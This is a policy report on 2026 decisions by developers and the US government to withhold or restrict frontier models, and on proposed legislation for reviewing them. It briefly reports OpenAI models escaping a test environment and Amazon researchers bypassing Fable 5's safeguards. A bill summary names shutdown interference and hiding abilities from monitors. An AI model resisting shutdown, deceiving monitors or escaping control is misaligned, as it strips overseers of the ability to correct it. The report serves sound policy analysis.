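# Independent Review of Decisions to Withhold or Restrict Frontier AI Models

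## Who decides today that a frontier model is withheld

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Customers normally use it over the internet, on computers that its developer (the company that trained it) runs or rents, so the developer can control who has access. An access decision is any decision about who may use a model, when and on what terms. Until 2026, the leading US developers largely made these decisions alone. Then, within about three months, Anthropic kept a model from the public because of the damage it could do to the world's software, the US government issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide, and OpenAI narrowed a launch because officials asked it to. Under independent review, a reviewer other than the decision-maker would judge whether such a decision was justified.

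A developer may never release a model, release it only to partners it chooses, or delay its launch. A government may require the developer to deny access to people of certain nationalities. Either may also withdraw a model after release, though this works reliably only while the developer controls every copy. The lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) warns in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that a recall may fail for open-source models, or where outsiders already know a model's parameters.

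Withholding is a developer's own decision not to release a model, or to release it only to chosen users. A restriction order is a government's order or request that a developer limit access. The term covers even polite requests because a company that has just watched a rival lose two products may not feel free to refuse.

Review also differs from evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In June 2026, for example, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested the original safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and an improved set. They agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Someone who accepts that result could conclude that the government had been wrong to restrict the model, or could still hold that even a rare failure is too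 many with a model this capable. A reviewer would have to choose between those positions and weigh the harm to people who lost access, which no test of safeguards measures.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview to chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and wanted maintainers of important software to fix it first. Anthropic also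 still lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model.

Outsiders could check some of this, because Anthropic published technical details of a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. That is sensible practice for unrepaired flaws, but it meant that outsiders could not see most of the evidence for the decision on the day it was made. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took Anthropic's side that same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

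Anthropic gave organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Most were large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. The others included two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations, which it described as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing scheme. Anthropic explained little else about how it chose participants, and it offered no appeal to those it turned down. It suggested that an independent body might one day take over the cybersecurity work, but said nothing about that body hearing complaints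 over access.

Those left out, including European banks, could do little more than complain. Payment Expert (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the banks GPT-5.5 instead, which the outlet described as a close replacement. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that the partners worked under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic later loosened so that they could share findings with regulators, other companies' security teams and the public.

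The Trump administration did have influence from outside the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was itself seeking wider access to Mythos in mid-April. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported that an administration official confirmed on 29 April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to roughly 70 more organisations. Some reports give the figure as 120, which is about the total of those 70 and the original 50 or so.

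It is unclear from press reports whether the White House was protecting the public or its own access to Anthropic's models. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own use. Anthropic replied that compute "is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). There was also a security concern, as Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

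The White House's opposition did not last, or the two sides settled it privately; Anthropic did not explain how it had overcome the objection. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This time it gave a criterion, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026): a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements. In October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access for which security teams can apply. This procedure is more regular, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

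### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic's next release, on Tuesday 9 June, had two versions built on the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in its announcement about expanding Glasswing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level capabilities generally. The release may not contradict that statement. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to block a great deal of harmless security work along with the harmful kind, so they may have been strong enough but not precise enough. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close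 to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. But no independent reviewer was required to ask Anthropic how the release fit with its earlier statement before hundreds of millions of people got the model.

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. He cited export control law, on a theory that some specialists doubt. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the key sentence, which imposed the requirement "until further notice" and extended it to "deemed" exports, meaning access by foreigners inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil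 penalties for any breach. He had not put the order through an interagency review, and an undersecretary later told Congress that he did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The exclusion was formally based on nationality, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

Reports differ on how fully Lutnick explained the restrictions. According to a Bloomberg story in News Times, he gave no basis for why they were necessary. According to a Reuters story in Dawn, he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger but gave no facts to support it. That would fit Anthropic's complaint, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received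 no specific details of the concern.

Over the following days, it gradually emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had learned of it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking ability, and that Anthropic had lost the government's trust by dismissing its concerns. Sources on Anthropic's side, however, told Fox Business that the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

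Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It repeated the work with older and weaker models, including competitors' models, and those models found the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They were well placed to judge how the shutdown harmed defenders, but they were less able to assess the bypass because Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government.

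The technical dispute could be settled, though the one over how the parties behaved may never be. A competent third party with the Amazon report and access to the models could have tested whether the bypass gave users the stronger model's full abilities or only a small part that was available elsewhere. Anthropic ran such a comparison, but it was a party to the dispute.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress, and allowed Mythos 5 to go to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access,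 but that the administration did not reveal how it had vetted them.

He withdrew the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms both steps, although Fable 5's users had waited nearly three weeks. It is a little less clear how widely Mythos 5 was restored. On 30 June Anthropic said it was back only for a set of US organisations, but a notice dated the next day lists access to both models as restored.

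Lutnick attributed the end of the order to his department's fresh assessment of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick mentioned this commitment in the 26 June letter but didn't elaborate. An outsider can't tell how much the filter and the promise each contributed to the government's change of mind.

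### The system that followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Trump had postponed an earlier signing over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's proposed review window from 90 days to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses those measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before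 releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days run before the release to partners, not before public release as press accounts often say, so the public may wait a good deal longer.

Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models, and that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company left off a partner list therefore could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

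The first big launch after the June letter was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

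OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for about 20 organisations (the count given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but it also gave the company's own uncertainty about how people might misuse the model as a reason for a phased release. Even with the government's request on the record, it is hard to say how much of the restriction was the government's and how much OpenAI would have chosen anyway. The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead on 8 July for a broad launch, which followed a day later.

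Within days there were reports that the arrangement was becoming permanent. CNBC reported on 17 July that officials would approve which companies get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI under a new programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, read this as a transfer of the decision from the developers to the government. The White House denied it, and Quartz (2026) quoted an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Quartz also described Fable 5 as still restricted, which was out of date by then. The denial may be legally accurate, but it seems inconsistent with the June letter, in which Lutnick had approved Anthropic's customers by name.

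The framework that might have clarified this is secret. Officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others at the White House on 4 August, and said they had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public does not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. One detail has been reported, an exemption for lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

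In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, so the companies that knew the rules were the big ones. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

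### Why people propose outside review

Public interest, self-interest or both could explain each of these restrictions. Anthropic may well have prevented a wave of cyberattacks by withholding Mythos Preview. It also gave some of the world's largest companies what ProMarket calls exclusive access in the months before it filed to go public. The White House may have opposed wider access because of the leak, or because it wanted the computing power.

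Lutnick may have acted on a real weakness in Fable 5. But his government was also in a long feud with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The people whose motives are in doubt hold the evidence that would distinguish these explanations: test results, the Amazon report, and the reasons for each name on a list.

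Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, gives the fullest statement of this worry. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines a president who withholds one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, and he writes for a progressive think tank that is openly hostile to this president. His point still holds, because under the present secrecy no outsider could rule out either case. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and would let a president restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

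In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic also agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It complained that it had not been through such a process.

### The case against review

The most practical objection to independent review is delay. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, so a reviewer who needed two months would have ruled after both had ended. When a restriction lasts longer, a dangerous model can stay in use if the order has to wait for the reviewer, and a mistaken order can keep defenders from their tools if it applies at once. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which does not leave much time for hearings. This is a strong argument against slow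 review, but a weaker one against a reviewer who works in days or who examines decisions afterwards to improve the next one.

The second worry is leaks. To judge the Mythos decision properly, a reviewer would need to see working attacks on software that millions of people still run, and each additional person who sees them raises the risk of a leak. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day even though Anthropic had picked the users itself. Trump's order applies rules on confidentiality and insider risk even to the government's own early access. But by June Anthropic had given some 200 organisations access to the model, so a handful of vetted reviewers would add little to the risk.

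A developer is also free not to sell, since companies do not ordinarily have to justify declining to launch a product. A reviewer with the power to order releases could force Anthropic to distribute Mythos Preview, which it believed to be dangerous. Such a reviewer would in effect be choosing the developer's customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

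The objection is strong against compelled release. It is much weaker against a reviewer who only publishes an opinion on whether the stated reasons are sound, or who asks why one hospital got the model and another did not. It does not apply to review of a restriction order, where the government is stopping a developer that wants to sell.

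## Setting the question, the deadline and the remedy

Before picking a reviewer, whoever sets up a review has to decide which decisions it covers, who can request it, who has to prove what, how fast the reviewer must rule and what the reviewer can do about a bad decision. These rules may matter more than who the reviewer is. Even a very able panel will achieve little if only the developer can request a review and the developer would rather stay on good terms with the government.

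### Restriction orders and withholding

Review of a restriction order protects a developer from the state. If the reviewer finds the order unjustified, the remedy is simply to end the order, and the developer can then resume sales if it still wants to.

A decision to withhold a model is harder for a reviewer to reverse, given the objection to compelled release. A company ordered to release a model would have to run it, build safeguards that may not exist yet and answer for what its new customers do. The reviewer would probably know the model less well than the people who trained it. Also, nobody can undo an attack that a mistaken release made possible, whereas a developer can correct a mistaken withholding the next month, though the losses in the meantime are real.

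When a developer withholds a model, a reviewer may therefore be able to do no more than give advice, require the developer to publish its reasons, or give outside testers access to check whether those reasons are true. These remedies would still be useful. For example, a few testers with access to Mythos Preview could have confirmed or contradicted Anthropic's central claim about the model's hacking ability.

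A reviewer could arguably go further once a developer has released a model to some customers. If the developer serves one bank and refuses another, it has already accepted that banks can use the model safely. The reviewer could make the developer reconsider the refusal under its own published criteria, which would interfere with the company much less than ordering it to release a model it has kept to itself.

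A review has to cover requests as well as formal orders, even though one limited to restriction orders is easier to defend. Otherwise, officials could avoid review by requesting a restriction instead of ordering it, as they did with GPT-5.6. When reviewing a request, the reviewer could ask the developer what it would have done without it. The developer might give a diplomatic answer, but that answer would be on record.

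### Who can ask for a review

The right to ask for a review is called standing. The developer is the obvious party to challenge a restriction order, since it has lost sales and can answer the technical case. But it may accept a bad order if it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next launch. If nobody else has standing, customers affected by the order cannot challenge it themselves.

Excluded customers are disadvantaged by the decision and can best describe how. When a developer withholds a model, they are the main candidates to bring a complaint, because the developer will not complain about itself. But a popular model has hundreds of millions of users, too many to hear individually. It would be workable to hear only organisations that applied unsuccessfully for access and associations that represent many users.

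Rivals understand the technology and would quickly notice if officials favoured one company. But they also have reasons to slow a competitor down or try to learn its secrets. A reviewer could accept a rival's complaint as a tip without showing the rival any evidence.

Researchers can test the claims behind a decision, and they usually have less money at stake. That makes them more credible, but it can also keep them out of US courts, which generally require a plaintiff to have suffered some injury. A reviewer that is not a court can drop this requirement.

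People whom an attacker would harm if access were too wide also have a stake in the review, but the developer, its customers and the researchers will mostly argue for more access. The government speaks for potential victims when a restriction order is disputed, and the developer does when its decision to withhold a model is disputed, though both have interests of their own. Letting any member of the public start a case would probably overwhelm a small reviewer, but the reviewer could accept written comments from anyone.

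The reviewer could also examine every restriction order without waiting for a complaint. This would cover cases where the developer would rather not complain, and the publicly known restrictions of 2026 are few enough to make it practical.

### Proof, deadlines and remedies

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which will happen often because nobody has much data on the misuse of a model released only days earlier. For a restriction order, there are good reasons to put the burden on the government. It is the party interfering, and it would have little reason to disclose what it knows if it could win by staying silent. The main counterargument is that officials sometimes have to act on fragments of intelligence, and an attack may happen before they can prove the danger. One compromise is to allow a short order on weak evidence and require stronger evidence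 for a long one.

When a developer withholds a model, it makes more sense for the complainant to carry the burden of proof. The developer would have to give its reasons, and the complainant would have to show what is wrong with them.

The standard of review is how strong the reasons must be for the reviewer to let a decision stand. At the lenient end, US judges ask whether an official's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Roughly, they check that the official considered the right things and explained the decision rationally, and if so they uphold it even if they would have decided differently. At the strict end, the reviewer decides the matter afresh. A lenient standard suits a reviewer without technical staff, but it offers little protection against a poor decision that the official has justified well on paper. A reviewer who decides afresh needs people who can test a model, or at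 least find flaws in someone else's test.

Because both of the restrictions that began in June 2026 ended within three weeks, a reviewer of restriction orders should give at least a preliminary answer within about a week and can publish a full opinion later. Withholdings tend to last longer, so a reviewer could reasonably take a month over one. The rules must also say what happens to a restriction order if the reviewer misses the deadline. Delay helps the government if the order stands until the reviewer rules, but if the order lapses, delay helps the developer, which then has a reason to slow the review by submitting too many documents.

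The remedy is what the reviewer can do about an unjustified decision. The reviewer could end a restriction order, send it back for better reasons or narrow it. Narrowing may be the most useful power. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as people abroad with no connection to the company, and a reviewer might have exempted the employees immediately while it considered the rest of the order.

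### An example with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these rules. A restriction is justified when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of serious misuse that the restriction would prevent, *H* is the harm that such misuse would do, and *C* is the cost of denied access.

All the numbers that follow are assumed. Suppose the government restricts a model for 30 days, serious misuse would do $10 billion of damage, and denying access for that period costs $200 million, including the damage from software flaws that defenders fail to find in time. The two sides balance when *p* is 2%, since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million.

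| Assumptions | Expected harm averted | Cost of denied access | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of misuse is 5% | $500 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Probability of misuse is 1% | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| Probability is 5%, but attackers could do 80% of the harm with other models | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| As in the row above, and customers can also replace 80% of what they lost | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |

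The last two rows show that the availability of similar models makes the restriction harder to justify only if attackers can replace the model more easily than customers can. Anthropic's June comparison with older models supported an argument of this kind. If other models serve attackers and customers equally well, both sides of the table's comparison shrink in proportion and the verdict stays the same.

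Now suppose that the evidence supports any probability from 1% to 5% and neither side can narrow the range. If the government must prove that the restriction is justified, it loses, because at 1% the restriction costs more than it saves. If the developer must prove that the restriction is unjustified, the developer loses on the same evidence, because at 5% the restriction is worth having. A reviewer who asks only whether the official's view was reasonable would also uphold the order, because 5% is within the range. If the government had only to show that its view is more likely right than wrong, the outcome would depend on where in the range the true figure probably lies.

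An order that was right on the first day can be wrong two weeks later, which is a good reason to give every order an expiry date. In this example, the order costs about $6.7 million for each day it lasts, while the danger may fall. If the only danger is one technique for getting around the safeguards, and the developer builds a filter that stops it 99% of the time, the probability of harm drops from 5% to 0.05%. The expected harm averted then drops to $5 million, which is less than the cost of one more day of denied access.

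Figures in real cases will be less exact, and some people will object to measuring deaths and lost sales on one scale. The calculation still helps identify which number the parties disagree about. A reviewer can also apply it to decisions to withhold a model, but finding such a decision unjustified more easily supports a critical opinion than an order to release the model.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

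The most detailed design for restriction orders is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July that has not become law. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk that is foreseeable and material. The risk must be that the model would contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of three kinds: help with a weapon, including a cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

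The process has two stages. The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. The secretary may renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

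Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must withdraw it once they are met or the risk has passed. If the developer applies for withdrawal, the secretary has 14 days to answer. This would be a clear improvement on Lutnick's June letter, which was open-ended.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a term the bill does not define. These rules give a developer stronger protection than Anthropic had in June.

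The hearing is not independent, however, because the secretary decides the outcome and chooses any hearing officer. The first outsider to judge the order would be a federal district judge in Washington, who could set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. The government bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but in court the developer would have to overcome a standard that favours the government.

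The timing of court review is also a problem. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. An order as short as the one in June could begin and end without any judge reviewing it, and possibly without a decision from the hearing. Challenging a final order in court does not suspend it unless the judge says so. A developer that ignored the order in the meantime would risk penalties of up to $10 million a day, and could not contest a final order's validity when the government sought to enforce it.

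Congress would learn more than the public. The secretary must send the relevant committees each order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary, and report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and withdrawals, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days, the public might never see the reasons for it.

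Section 8 also requires the secretary to find a catastrophic risk but not to weigh it against the losses from denied access, which are the other half of the calculation above. The bill does include such a test elsewhere, but only for the private verification organisations that would assess the largest developers. Under that test, protection is acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In the assumed example, a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage might well count as "material", so the secretary could lawfully impose a restriction that did more harm than good.

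The bill is unclear about how to treat similar models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer could not use this exclusion by pointing to a competitor's model. But the clause on weapons covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a competitor sells to everyone is publicly available. This ambiguity would have affected Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models.

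Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which is broad enough to include some informal pressure. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable and let the developer sue, and an informal request is already unenforceable. Officials could also cite a different ground. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a successor might argue that this is a matter of export control, so section 8 does not apply. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was still a substantial part of the reason.

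Only the developer can request the hearing or apply for withdrawal. The court review provision does not specify who may sue, so an excluded customer might try to sue under general administrative law, but the bill gives that customer no express right.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the homeland security secretary, who would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

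The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. These incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The response must be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down.

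This trigger is narrower than section 8's in that a mere risk is not enough. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who wrote the bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, supported it by citing both the White House's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI and a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. The bill fits the break-in much better. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, does not obviously cause a covered incident. The bill also has no clause making it the only route, so the commerce secretary could still use export law.

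The company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer. That is much quicker than the FRONTIER Act's hearing, but the secretary could refuse the request simply by not answering. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. On this point the company would be better off than under the FRONTIER Act, which keeps most claims out of court during the provisional stage.

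In most other respects it is worse off. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for ending one, and it does not assign the burden of proof. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require that it be published.

Neither bill lets an outsider, such as an excluded bank, challenge a developer's own decision to withhold a model. The closest provisions are the disclosure duties in the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it deploys the model. Deployment includes giving the model to any third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited release such as Project Glasswing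 would therefore probably require a report, while a model that stayed entirely inside the company would not. Large developers would also have to publish how they decide whether to deploy a model at all.

### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill looks close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill went to two House committees. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Lieu wanted it passed this year, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), but PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by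 mid-September.

Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, writes that the chair of the House energy committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. Trahan published an updated summary on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Faisal reports that the new version would put a Senate-confirmed official in charge of an AI security office in the Commerce Department and provide for corrective orders when serious risks go unaddressed. The deadlines and burdens in section 8 may therefore change.

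Both bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and Faisal expects the new committee leaders to favour stronger oversight. A new bill would still need Trump's signature, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as opposed to regulation.

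## Government AI institutes as reviewers

The US and UK governments and the European Commission already employ people to test frontier models or check their developers' safety work, so giving these people the job would be the quickest way to set up a review. They would have to do more than they do now, because a test result is not enough to show whether a decision to withhold or restrict a model was justified.

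### What these bodies can offer

Few people outside the developers have as much practice with frontier models as the testers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so its testers can see what a user could do after getting around them. That experience was relevant to the dispute in June, which depended on how much of the model's hacking ability Amazon's researchers had unlocked.

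An institute that works with several developers can also compare their unreleased models. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 only with models its competitors had released. CAISI might have known that a competitor was about to launch an equally capable model, in which case restricting Fable 5 would have gained little time. CAISI might have to keep such a comparison confidential, but could still take it into account.

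Government testers can also use secret intelligence. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* makes a similar case for state evaluators. The probability of serious misuse depends on what a model can do and on whether a hostile intelligence service is trying to get hold of it. A private auditor could measure the model's capabilities but would not normally know about such an attempt.

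Early access matters because disputes can be short. In the same article, which predates February 2025, UK AISI said its quickest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. More thorough tests, partly done by hand, took another week or two, and the deepest took several weeks. A reviewer that first saw the model on the day of a restriction order could therefore say little with confidence before an order as short as June's ended. An institute that had tested the model before launch would only need to examine what was new.

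### CAISI and the department above it

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department. But NIST describes it as acting under Lutnick's direction as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST says the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements". That aim is reasonable for a testing partner, but a reviewer would sometimes have to tell the same companies that their decisions were wrong.

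CAISI is also small. ABC News reports that it has lost staff and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost his job within days of starting. His replacement was apparently Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described in May as newly appointed. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The administration stopped CAISI from publishing just before the June dispute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's executive order. The Journal's story appeared on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and three days before Lutnick's letter. The pause had not ended by November.

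Some of the protest came from Trump's own party. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had exposed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. Budd did not ask for CAISI to be independent, and he welcomed the National Security Agency's part in the work. He argued that outside researchers and companies learn from published tests. They could also use the results to check whether a restriction made sense.

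Trump's executive order does not guarantee CAISI a role in deciding which models the order covers. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials designing the testing process must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. But the Commerce Department is not among the offices that the director of the NSA must consult when deciding which models are covered.

### The move towards the White House

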